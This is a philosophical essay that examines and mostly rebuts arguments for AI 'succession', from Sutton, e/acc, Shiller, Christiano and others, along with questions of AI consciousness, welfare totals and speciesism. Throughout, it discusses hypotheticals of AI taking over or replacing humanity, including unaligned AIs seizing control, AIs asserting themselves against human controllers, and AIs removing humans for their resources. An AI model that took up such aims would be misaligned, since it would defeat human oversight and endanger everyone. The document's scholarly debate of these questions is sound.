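Sutton's case for welcoming succession begins with the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages. First there was dust, which formed stars, and the stars made planets, at least one of which developed life. He calls living things replicators, meaning that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. For example, two parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. The fourth stage is design, in which people will understand the minds they build and so be able to change them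 in new ways and at new speeds. Those minds will then design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring this about.

Today's AI does not fit the fourth stage very well. Patel raised the worry that power is going to "entities we don't fully understand", and by Sutton's definition that lack of understanding makes them partly replicators. Sutton's preferred kind of AI might not fit either. He wants an agent that develops its own concepts from experience, with as little built-in human knowledge as possible. Its designers could understand all five pages of its code and still have little idea what sort of mind had developed. They would be in roughly the same position as parents, who can produce a child without understanding how its mind works.

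More importantly, a later stage is not necessarily better than an earlier one. Many physicists expect the last stars to burn out eventually, leaving a cold, dark universe. That would be a major transition, but it would be strange to feel proud of it.

Sutton also suggests that we could regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve. He says this is our choice, though he finds it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. But if kinship with AI is a choice, it gives people who choose differently no reason to celebrate. Patel objects that kinship wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because the Nazis were human too, and we would not want to hand power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis.

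Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls the world now, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was change too, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change it would bring. Sutton granted that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it because we were here first. He also said it was very important that change be voluntary.

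Consent is very important, but it fits poorly with the rest of Sutton's argument. If succession needs our consent, we might refuse, so it can't also be inevitable. Sutton could reply that each person may choose whether to accept a brain implant, for example, while the overall trend continues. But someone who turned down the implant would still live, without having been asked, in a world that AIs and augmented people controlled.

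His other moral argument concerns how we treat AIs. In Toronto he said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we should regard some of them as more like citizens. He also warned that AIs we hold down might one day assert themselves as our successors. The moral claim depends on whether AIs have interests of their own. If they do, enslaving them would be wrong, and the remedy would be freedom and equal rights. Freed slaves did not gain a right to replace their former owners, so the argument supports coexistence. It may also support not building such minds at all, if controlling them would be wrong and freeing them would be dangerous.

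### Effective accelerationism and the second law of thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, drew their argument from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, such as that in sunlight or petrol. Using it up produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out energy has become.

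They argue that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy. In their view, life spreads because more living things use more energy, and intelligence helps life find more of it. Companies and states are larger organisms that do the same, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that steers resources to the companies and states that capture and use energy best. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. It has no particular allegiance to biology, and Jezos thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars.

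The e/acc argument from physics starts from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance of a microscopic process with the chance of the same process running backwards. The forward process is more likely by a factor of e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy it produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. This is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and the e/acc argument requires a comparison between two different futures.

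Jeremy England, the physicist whose work Jezos and bayeslord cite, derived a formula for that second comparison in 2015. Using up energy is only one of several factors in the formula. Another is how easily a system can get from its present state to each outcome. A haystack would release far more heat by burning than by sitting in a field, but without a spark it can sit there for years.

England's theory that matter tends to organise itself to absorb energy, which he calls dissipative adaptation, is also much less established than the theorem. In 2014 the Harvard biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich told Quanta magazine that England's ideas were promising but extremely speculative, especially when applied to life. England and a colleague later found something like the effect in computer simulations of simple chemical networks. Extending that result to capitalism and superintelligence takes several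 more leaps, which Jezos and bayeslord support with analogies rather than measurements. They also assert, without evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, so nobody needs to worry about building them. If they are wrong, humanity could be sacrificed for a universe of unconscious machines, which would be a terrible outcome.

Even if the physics were perfect, the argument would still go wrong, because it switches from entropy to utility. Early in the notes, living things turn free energy into *entropy*. Later, when the notes describe e/acc as following the will of the universe, civilisations turn free energy into *utility*. Utility sounds worth having, but the physics is about entropy, which burning down a library also produces. Nothing in the physics shows that producing more entropy does anyone any good.

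The will of the universe is also a poor guide to action, because appealing to it supports e/acc and its opponents equally. Regulators are made of matter and obey thermodynamics like everyone else, so if governments banned advanced AI tomorrow, the ban would be as much a product of physics as the AI.

Jezos and bayeslord also argue from evolution that if every species among our ancestors had feared new branches of the family tree, we would never have emerged. That may be true, but we also owe our existence to the asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs, and we can be glad that we exist without wanting another asteroid to hit.

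### From "will" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Sutton does this in one sentence of *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he suggests that we can see AI as an inevitable stage in the history of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced".

His conclusion depends on the unstated premise that we should embrace whatever is inevitable, which is clearly false. Everyone will die eventually, but we still punish murderers because they decide when and how their victims die. Similarly, even if AI is certain to replace humanity one day, it matters whether that happens in fifty years or in a million, and whether anyone is killed.

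E/acc needs a different premise, that we should promote whatever thermodynamics makes more likely. One reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he says the universe wills her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry, he hasn't explained why returning these elements to the soil matters more than her life.

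Inevitability has some moral relevance. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if we can't prevent succession, we are not to blame for failing to. It may also be wise to face it calmly, but that doesn't require us to be proud of it, much less to help it along.

Sutton doesn't rely on inevitability alone. He also thinks that understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities, and he told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". These are the right kind of reason because they concern whether the outcome would be good. But three months later he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so even he doesn't seem to think a good outcome is guaranteed.

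Sigal Samuel, in her Vox article, objects that successionists rely on hidden assumptions about cosmic purpose. Sutton's stages and e/acc's will of the universe certainly need some. For either to give anyone a reason to act, all of these would have to be true:

- The universe has a purpose, and not merely a history.
- The purpose is to produce more intelligence, rather than more stars or more beetles.
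- We can work out what the purpose is from the small part of the history that we have seen.
- We ought to serve the purpose, even if doing so costs us our existence.

Physics supports none of them. A religious person might accept the first, but few religions teach the second. The last would be doubtful even if the others were true. If scientists discovered that the purpose of the universe was to produce as much pain as possible, decent people would try to prevent that.

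### If nobody can stop it, is preparing for it the only useful choice?

A successionist can drop the cosmic purpose and argue more practically that if succession is coming whatever we do, complaining about it is a waste of time and the only useful thing left is to make it go well. Sutton tells Patel that he is "just trying to be realistic". Some people who build AI reason this way without welcoming the result. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a superintelligent AI to rule us permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now, and that he feared a worse one, that we might all die.

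The argument for preparing is the best in the group, because it doesn't assume that what is inevitable is good. If there is a fair chance that AI will take over, it makes sense to work out how to give AIs decent values and how to protect people who have lost their power. Patel compares giving AIs values to raising children. Good parents don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton would rather change the world that AIs live in, so that cooperating makes sense for them. That is also preparation, but his objection to aligning AIs with people's goals rules out much of what a worried person would want to try.

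The argument justifies giving up on prevention only if prevention is hopeless. Even if there were an 80% chance that nothing could stop succession, it would be reckless to ignore the 20% chance that something could, because humanity's survival is at stake. Slowing AI down would also give people more time to prepare for it, so they don't have to choose between the two.

The inevitability of replacement would give even less support to building the successor faster. Preparing for an inevitable outcome is wise, but that doesn't entitle anyone to hasten it. Teslo found the lab employee resigned to replacement, as if someone else had already settled the matter. But he is one of the people settling it. He could truthfully say that his colleagues would carry on if he quit, but so could each of them, and so could every employee of every rival lab. Their own decisions to continue make up much of what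 they call unstoppable.

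## Could a world of AI minds be better than ours, and would that justify replacing us?

A successionist who gives up on cosmic purpose can still argue that a world of AI minds would be better than ours. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes that case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) without appealing to evolution or physics. He starts from the view, which most people already hold, that we should leave a good world to whoever comes after us. He concludes that once we can build artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and let them have the planet.

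### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds with everything that matters morally about natural ones, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the ability to love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations will be.
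4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

Nobody would have to die early. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before, or people could raise artificial children instead, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller thinks that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that we would have a duty to do it. He allows that people who went on having children might be doing nothing wrong.

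Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose we could make ourselves slightly richer by leaving a ruined climate to people born in 200 years. Most of us think that would be wrong. But a policy that big changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the ruined climate would never have existed without the policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. (Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.) Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because it produces a worse-off population when we could have had a better-off one. He concludes that we have just as much reason to choose the better-off population when the choice is between ordinary lives and wonderful ones.

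The natural reply is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. It is wrong to steal your neighbour's car, for example, but not wrong to decline to buy her one. Shiller answers that this distinction applies only when a particular person has something to lose, and the people of the far future don't exist yet. He adds that nearly every major policy will help some future people and harm others, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

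This is a good argument for taking the welfare of future people seriously. It supports replacement only if artificial creatures count as our future generations, and the climate example doesn't show that they do, because it compares two human populations. Shiller appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select whichever of their possible children can expect the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if the child is made of silicon. But a couple choosing between embryos will have a child of their own either way, and Shiller is asking them to have none. Whether they may prefer a child because it is human depends on whether partiality towards one's own kind is a prejudice.

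One objection to the fourth premise is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller expects it to be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and even perfect humans would still need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that our flaws give life its depth. But we don't teach our children to waste money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. And if some flaws are good for us, Shiller says, we could give artificial creatures exactly the flaws that are good for them, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the right ones.

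The argument may have implications that some of its supporters would dislike. Shiller thinks it about equally plausible that we should remove all animal life from the Earth as well, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could make better use of the space. That should alarm people who reject human exceptionalism for the sake of animals.

The fifth premise is the hardest to combine with the rest, because Shiller rules out force. According to Torres's 2025 article on extinction by superintelligence, the smallest human population that could sustain itself is somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people. If even one person in every 200,000 alive today insisted on having children, and their descendants did too, humanity would survive. So although Shiller calls his proposal replacement, a plan that respects everyone's freedom to have children would probably end in a form of coexistence,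 with a small human population living beside a large artificial one. Shiller is fairly relaxed about that. In reply to the worry that a world without us would be less diverse, he says that keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal.

Shiller also accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds, or that we could know we had. They could also hold that humans have something nothing else can replace, or that we owe very little to future generations. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know whether we had created artificial minds, but he warns that relying on this doubt is precarious because a better theory of the mind could remove it.

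### Does a successor have to be conscious?

Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" campaign also depends on what AI minds would be like. In his talk at the San Francisco meeting that Wired reported on, he said the successor should be conscious and have "autopoiesis", a word biologists use for self-making. He uses it to mean the ability to keep evolving and exploring new experiences. He thinks most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, so he wants a successor that would look for it.

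Not all guests on his podcast, The Trajectory, think of humanity's successor as a machine. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he interviews Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk. The successor in the title is an entire civilisation, which could presumably include people.

Faggella's two traits, consciousness and endless growth, are not enough to make replacement an improvement, because a mind could have both and still be miserable the whole time. For either Faggella or Shiller to be right, AI minds would have to be conscious and their lives would have to go well. We would also have to be able to tell whether both were true while we could still reverse the decision.

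Scott Alexander contrasts two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?*. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They argue about politics, put up monuments and make art that we could no more follow than a caveman could follow *Ulysses*. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, and their successors remember them fondly. In the other, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, without being conscious. Intelligent machines inherit the universe in both. Alexander expects something in between, and his judgment of it would depend on the details.

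He worries most about whether our successors would be conscious. If we are lucky, he says, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But consciousness may come with only a few kinds of information processing. In humans it is closely connected with brain waves, and AIs had nothing like them when he was writing in 2024. He would also want the successors to be separate individuals, and he isn't sure that millions of copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, in which case an AI built for only one purpose wouldn't have any.

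The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are open to the possibility that our AI successors would feel nothing. In 2024 they proposed preparing humanoid robots as a kind of insurance against human extinction, which they think would be a tragedy. The robots would learn to imitate our most important characteristics, so that they could carry on what was valuable about us if runaway climate change or an unstoppable pandemic were about to wipe us out.

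In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler explains how surviving as an unconscious machine could make sense. Some philosophers think that you survive as long as your chain of memories, beliefs and desires continues. If an unconscious machine can have those, you could survive as one. And if knowledge and achievement are good for you whether or not you experience them, this could even be good for you.

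Erler doesn't accept this himself. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, writing a great novel or mastering the piano without being aware of it. He also imagines a world populated by systems like AlphaZero, which keep advancing chess, science and art with no conscious being to notice. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value. The philosopher G. E. Moore might have disagreed, because he argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could see either. But even if Moore was right, few people would give up 8 billion human lives for a more beautiful world.

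The insurance policy has practical problems too. Erler points out that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction, and that a rogue AI that killed us might well interfere with the robots. An AI strong enough to protect the robots would probably have been strong enough to protect us. He still thinks a fallback is sensible, and he is right that we shouldn't just hope for the best. But having a fallback in case we go extinct gives no one a reason to replace us.

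### Could we tell whether AI minds are conscious?

Shiller gives a basic argument that we could build artificial minds with feelings such as pain. We think that dogs feel pain because they behave much as we do when hurt, and because similar brain processes cause that behaviour. If engineers built an artificial brain that worked like ours and produced the same behaviour, we would have much the same evidence that it felt pain.

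The evidence is much worse for today's AI. A chatbot that learned to write from billions of pages of human text will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any, because the people who wrote those pages talked about theirs. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test meant to avoid this problem. Examiners would ask an AI questions such as whether it can imagine existing without its hardware, to see whether it grasps the idea of an inner life. But the test works only if the AI has not learned how humans discuss consciousness, which rules out any system trained on the internet.

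Researchers can also look inside the system. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features drawn from leading scientific theories of consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information between different parts of the mind. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. AI has changed enormously since then, but the method's main weakness is still that it assumes the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If consciousness also requires a living body, a machine could have all 14 features without being conscious.

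Even though we don't know whether AI systems are conscious, it makes sense to avoid hurting one if there is a fair chance that it can suffer. This caution requires little sacrifice, and we can stop if we turn out to be wrong. But nobody could correct a mistake about a successor once the last human had gone, and if the successor wasn't conscious, nobody would be left to care about the mistake.

### What would the AIs want?

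Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has asked when we should be happy to see an *unaligned* AI flourish, meaning one that isn't trying to do what we want. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance that we build an aligned AI and a 10% chance that we go extinct. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

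He thinks some AIs could pass. In a deliberately implausible example, researchers simulate the Earth, let evolution run until it produces a civilisation almost as advanced as ours, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody would have designed these beings to serve us, but they would have evolved as we did. The researchers could also watch how they behaved before handing over control, including whether they were willing to hand over control to a civilisation that *they* had simulated if the alternative was a risk of extinction.

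Christiano's estimates show how uncertain this question is. In 2018, his best guess was that finding a good unaligned successor could recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align AI. He said more thought might lower the figure to nothing or raise it above 90%.

He also thinks that what an AI wants matters much more than what it experiences, because a superintelligence will fill the world with whatever it aims at. If its goal is worthless, a few of the things it makes may happen to be conscious and happy, but probably not many, because nobody is trying to make them so. A successor could therefore have a rich inner life and still create a universe with almost nothing good in it.

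*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people are too quick to dismiss unaligned AI because they imagine a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Its evidence for this is a Twitter poll, which is weak, but the point is reasonable. An AI that has learned from human writing may well want things we would recognise. That is only partly reassuring, because most people who have done terrible things also wanted things we recognise.

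An AI world could also be worse than an empty one. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour effectively. A superintelligence that needed trillions of simple worker minds might find the same method efficient, and if it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder one. Shiller's second premise, that leaving out our faults will be comparatively easy, assumes that the designers will be in control and use that control well.

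### An invented example

To illustrate the total view with made-up numbers, suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 60 units each or 100 billion AI minds with 90 units each. The humans' welfare adds up to 600 billion units and the AI minds' to 9,000 billion, which is 15 times as much.

We might not know whether the AI minds would have any welfare. If *p* is the chance that they would, replacing everyone gives an expected total of *p* × 9,000 billion. That is more than 600 billion whenever *p* is greater than 600/9,000, or about 6.7%. So on the total view, if we choose by expected totals, replacement is better even if there is a 90% chance that the AI minds would have no welfare.

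Most people would refuse that bet, and they don't have to reject the total view to do so. The total view ranks outcomes, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to judging a gamble by its average outcome when one possible outcome is a universe with no conscious beings.

The example also leaves out suffering. If there were a 30% chance that the AI minds had a welfare of 90 and a 25% chance that they had a welfare of −90, their expected total would be 5% of 9,000 billion, or 450 billion, which is less than humanity's total.

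The 6.7% depends on the figures chosen, and realistic ones might favor AI much more. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than we do from the same resources. A digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting a lifetime of experience into days. It could copy itself in minutes and might need only a little electricity. If AI minds produced 15,000 times as much welfare as humans, replacement would produce more expected welfare at any chance above 0.0067%. Evidence about consciousness would then hardly affect the result, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

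Humanity loses in the example even though a unit of welfare counts equally no matter who has it. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether a being that far surpassed us in reasoning, or in friendship, work and play, might have higher moral standing than we do, just as many people think we have higher moral standing than dogs. If so, the gap in the example would be even wider.

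### What if there is enough for everyone?

Shiller's case depends on scarcity, since he wants the resources that humans use. But an economy run by superintelligent AIs might have far more to go round. Let resources grow a thousandfold in the example, and suppose that humans keep 0.1% of them. That is exactly as much as all of humanity had before, so 10 billion people can go on living as well as they did. Here are the totals, in billions of units:

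| Who gets the resources | If AI minds have welfare | If they have none |
|---|---|---|
| AI minds get everything | 9,000,000 | 0 |
| AI minds get 99.9%, humans 0.1% | 8,991,600 | 600 |
| Humans get everything | 600,000 | 600,000 |

If the AI minds have welfare, getting rid of us raises total welfare by 8,400 in 9 million, or less than 0.1%. If they don't, it removes 10 billion decent human lives and leaves no welfare at all.

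The total view still favours full replacement whenever the chance that AI minds have welfare is above 6.7%, because the last 0.1% would do 15 times more good in AI hands, just as it would have before the economy grew. But full replacement would now be an improvement of less than a tenth of one percent. Someone would have to be almost certain of the total view to wipe out humanity for so small a gain, and nobody should be that certain about a theory that philosophers have argued over for more than a century.

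Growth matters more to us than to the total. If humans kept 0.1% of *today's* resources, the total would fall by the same tiny percentage, but there would be room for only 10 million of us. So the case for sharing is far easier to accept if AI makes the world much richer. If it doesn't, people would have to choose between large numbers of humans and large numbers of AI minds.

Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think that from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. They therefore suggest that people who disagree about the value of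 digital minds should work together to make a split more likely and both extremes less likely. That seems right, and it makes replacement much harder to defend, because a successionist would have to explain why AI minds need the last 0.01%.

However, humans could live very comfortably on their 0.01% of the resources and still have no say over anything else, which is what happens in a handover.

### From "better" to "justified"

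Even if a world of AI minds would contain more welfare than ours, and there weren't enough resources for both them and us, it wouldn't follow that we should let them replace us.

People who hold a person-affecting view would say that we have no reason to create the 100 billion AI minds. On that view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case, and minds we never create don't miss out on anything. But the view has two awkward consequences. It makes it hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who wouldn't otherwise have been born. It also gives us no objection to a voluntary and painless extinction, in which everyone decides not to have children and nobody minds, because that isn't worse for anyone.

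Torres's 2025 article distinguishes how bad it would be to *go* extinct from how bad it would be to *be* extinct, two questions that are easy to confuse. Nearly everyone agrees that if a superintelligence killed us all, going extinct would be horrific. More than 8 billion people would die early, and they would suffer in a way that people in other disasters don't, because they couldn't comfort each other by saying it's not the end of the world.

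Torres thinks, with some qualifications, that this is all that would be bad about extinction. Other philosophers think being extinct would be a further loss. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity survived another 10 million years with a steady population and 100-year lives, about 500 trillion people would be born. Many people who worry about the long-term future think losing all those lives would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

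But the further loss is a reason to oppose replacement only if AI couldn't make up for it. If total welfare is what matters, happy AI minds could supply it. If what matters is finishing the scientific theories that humans began, AIs could do that, probably faster. They could also remember the dead. So someone could think extinction by asteroid would be the worst possible outcome and, by the same argument, see extinction by AI as progress. To object to both, you need to think that humanity itself has a value no successor could provide.

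The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general version of that idea in "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought that we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. A curator who agreed to burn a Vermeer in exchange for a slightly better painting would care about the amount of beauty in the museum, but not about the Vermeer. In the same way, the total view treats people as containers for welfare, and someone who would replace humanity with a species that had slightly more welfare doesn't value humanity.

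Cohen didn't think the reason to keep a valuable thing is always decisive, and a successor with 15 times our welfare might outweigh it. It also isn't clear what Shiller's plan would destroy, since everybody alive would live out their natural lives. But the human species would end, along with its languages, families and traditions. Most people value those things too, though they would have to decide how much they value them.

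In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to this value is to make sure humanity survives, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible. This explains why someone might be horrified by extinction without feeling any duty to have ten children. It also fits well with coexistence with AI, because 10 billion people living on 0.1% of the resources are enough to keep humanity going.

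Shiller would reply that AI minds could have anything that makes humanity valuable, and that they could reason, love and write symphonies better than we do. He thinks the only thing they couldn't have is naturalness, and he sees no good reason to value that so highly. This is a fair challenge to anyone who bases humanity's value on its talents. It's less of a problem for Cohen, because nobody loves the Vermeer only for qualities that another painting could have. We can value our species and its history the way we value that particular painting.

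Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) challenges Shiller's claim that extinction would do us little harm. Scheffler imagines that everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, though nobody dies early. He thinks that most people would find this devastating and that many activities would lose their point. It's hard to see why a 30-year-old would devote her life to a cancer treatment that will take 60 years to develop if there will be no patients. He thinks much of the meaning in our lives depends on the assumption that other people will live after us. If so, the last generations would lose a great deal by making room for AI, even if they had good company and plenty to eat.

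Perhaps AI minds could take the place of those people. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that we need a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after our own, and that robots could help provide it. This would work better for some people than for others. A novelist might be happy to have robot readers, but the cancer researcher would still have no patients. A father who hoped to teach his grandchildren to fish might not feel that a robot was a substitute, even if it enjoyed fishing. Danaher's argument is also only a reason to create artificial offspring, which we could do while still having human children.

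All of these objections apply even if everyone agrees to the replacement. There is a simpler objection to AIs replacing us by force. Alexander imagines that a fleet of advanced aliens, who are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams of their own, is coming to kill us and take the Earth. We have one trick that could stop them, and he expects that even Larry Page would want us to use it. Alexander explains that the basic rights to life, liberty and property come before questions about whose civilisation is superior.

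### Would coexistence last?

If sharing requires so little sacrifice, coexistence looks much better than replacement. Torres thinks coexistence is an illusion, since posthumans would not need us and would have other uses for our resources. Torres adds that some futurists already suggest ethical reasons for not keeping us around, such as that human lives are too sad.

This argument has some merit. In the example, AI minds that cared only about the total amount of good would take our 0.1%, because they could do more good with it. Even if they let us keep it, someone could later use the same argument to cut our share to 0.01%. A promise of coexistence would give us little protection unless somebody could enforce it. Many peoples have signed treaties that reserved land for them and then lost it to a stronger neighbour.

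But Torres assumes that powerful beings keep only what is useful to them, and that isn't true even of us. We look after elderly parents, maintain cathedrals that we don't worship in, and set aside land for gorillas. We have also treated gorillas very badly, so these examples don't guarantee that posthumans would keep us. They do show that posthumans wouldn't necessarily get rid of us just because we were useless to them, especially if keeping us takes less than a thousandth of what they own.

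Torres's prediction is also a problem for successionists. Shiller describes creatures that are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise". AI minds like that would be unlikely to get rid of us to gain another 0.1%. If they would, they are not the creatures he described, and we have no reason to step aside for them. Alexander makes a similar point about his aliens when he says that if they want to kill us, they are less superior than they think.

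Even kind successors could bring humanity to an end, by being such good company that people stopped having children. Torres could then be right about how coexistence ends, though nobody would have forced it on us. But as long as the AIs really did leave people free to choose, a few tens of thousands who wanted grandchildren would be enough to prevent extinction.

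## Is preferring humans a prejudice?

Suppose a building is on fire and you have time to save only one of two strangers. Ruth is a woman, and Otto is an AI mind running on a computer in another room. Both are conscious, are frightened of dying, have friends and are halfway through writing a novel, and nobody has a backup copy of either. Many people would save Ruth and, if asked why, would say that she is human.

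Shiller's case for replacing humanity treats biological and artificial beings alike, so it rules out saving Ruth purely because she is human. Saving her for that reason would be speciesist, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species alone. The dispute is over whether speciesism is always wrong.

### Ryder, Singer and equal consideration

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against animal experiments that he circulated in Oxford. He wanted it to sound like "racism". He argued that scientists since Darwin had found no essential biological difference between humans and other animals, so it made no sense to draw an almost total moral distinction between them. That argument is incomplete, because sharing traits with someone doesn't settle what you owe them.

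The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His principle of equal consideration of interests holds that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. In his example, a slap that a horse would barely feel through its thick skin would hurt a baby badly, so it is worse to slap the baby. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer thinks it would be just as wrong to hit the horse that hard for no good reason. The principle doesn't require us to treat everyone the same way. We don't wrong a pig by denying it a vote, because it has no interest in voting.

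By assumption, Ruth and Otto have equal interests in staying alive, so Singer's principle gives you no reason to save Ruth first. Tossing a coin would be just as good.

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, argues in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, a charge Kagan had found compelling for years. In a later paper, François Jaquet presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about how to read Singer's principle. If it means that similar interests always count equally, it has counterexamples. For instance, a murderer's interest in staying out of prison would count as much as an innocent person's, which few people believe. If it means that similar interests count equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between the beings who have them, it is easier to accept, but it assumes what Singer needs to prove, because the two sides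 disagree about whether species is a relevant difference.

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer replies that Kagan has misunderstood the principle. But critics of speciesism also argue from something nearly everyone already believes.

### The argument from impaired humans

Some people are born with cognitive impairments so severe that they will never speak or make plans. The argument compares them with animals:

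1. Some humans have no greater capacity for reason, language or self-awareness than a pig has.
2. It would be terribly wrong to kill those humans for food or use them in painful experiments.
3. What makes it wrong is either their capacities or their membership of our species.
4. Membership of a species makes no moral difference in itself.
5. So their capacities make it wrong, and it is just as wrong to do these things to a pig.

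One objection to the third premise is that these people are also somebody's daughter or brother, but that doesn't explain why it would be wrong to experiment on an orphan whom nobody visits.

Someone who is certain that we may eat pigs could also run the argument in reverse and conclude that impaired humans have less protection than we thought. Singer holds that killing is most serious when the victim is a person, meaning a self-aware being with a sense of its own future, and accepts that killing a newborn is sometimes permissible. So the argument shows that common beliefs about humans and pigs are inconsistent, but not which of them to reject. A defender of human exceptionalism will reject the fourth premise.

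The AI version is simpler because Otto has all the capacities of an ordinary adult, so it doesn't require a comparison with impaired humans. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties, not what a mind is made of, bear directly on moral status. They conclude that some *possible* AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to ours. They deliberately keep this conclusion weak so that it doesn't depend on any prediction about technology, and it could be true even if no one ever builds such an AI.

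None of this supports replacing anyone. Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist", a word borrowed from the animal movement. The principle behind the word, equal consideration, protects Ruth as much as Otto, and someone who dismissed her death because she was only human would also violate it. A successionist needs a further premise to argue from equal consideration to replacement, such as one about the sheer number of AI minds.

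A mind far above ours might also have a higher status. The philosopher Robert Nozick warned meat-eaters that if we may eat animals because we are smarter, then much smarter aliens may eat us. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, points out that a meat-eater can avoid this conclusion by considering how much an animal understands, rather than how far it falls below us. If it is wrong to eat any creature above a certain level of understanding, and humans are above that level, then it would still be wrong for smarter aliens to eat us.

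### More important to us

Williams's essay, published in 2006, three years after his death, is the defence of preferring humans that critics take most seriously. He begins by conceding that humans don't matter to the universe, since he thinks it has no point of view and so nothing matters to it. For the same reason, he has no patience with people who feel crushed by how small we are. In his view, our smallness would count against us only if there were a cosmic standard of importance.

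That leaves our own point of view, from which humans are certainly important. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Williams thinks this shows only that human beings are "more important to us", which is hardly surprising.

He then asks his critics why self-awareness and rationality should matter if being human doesn't. If they answer that we care about those properties, he can reply that we care about humans too. If they answer that a world containing self-aware beings is simply better, he suspects them of bringing back the cosmic point of view.

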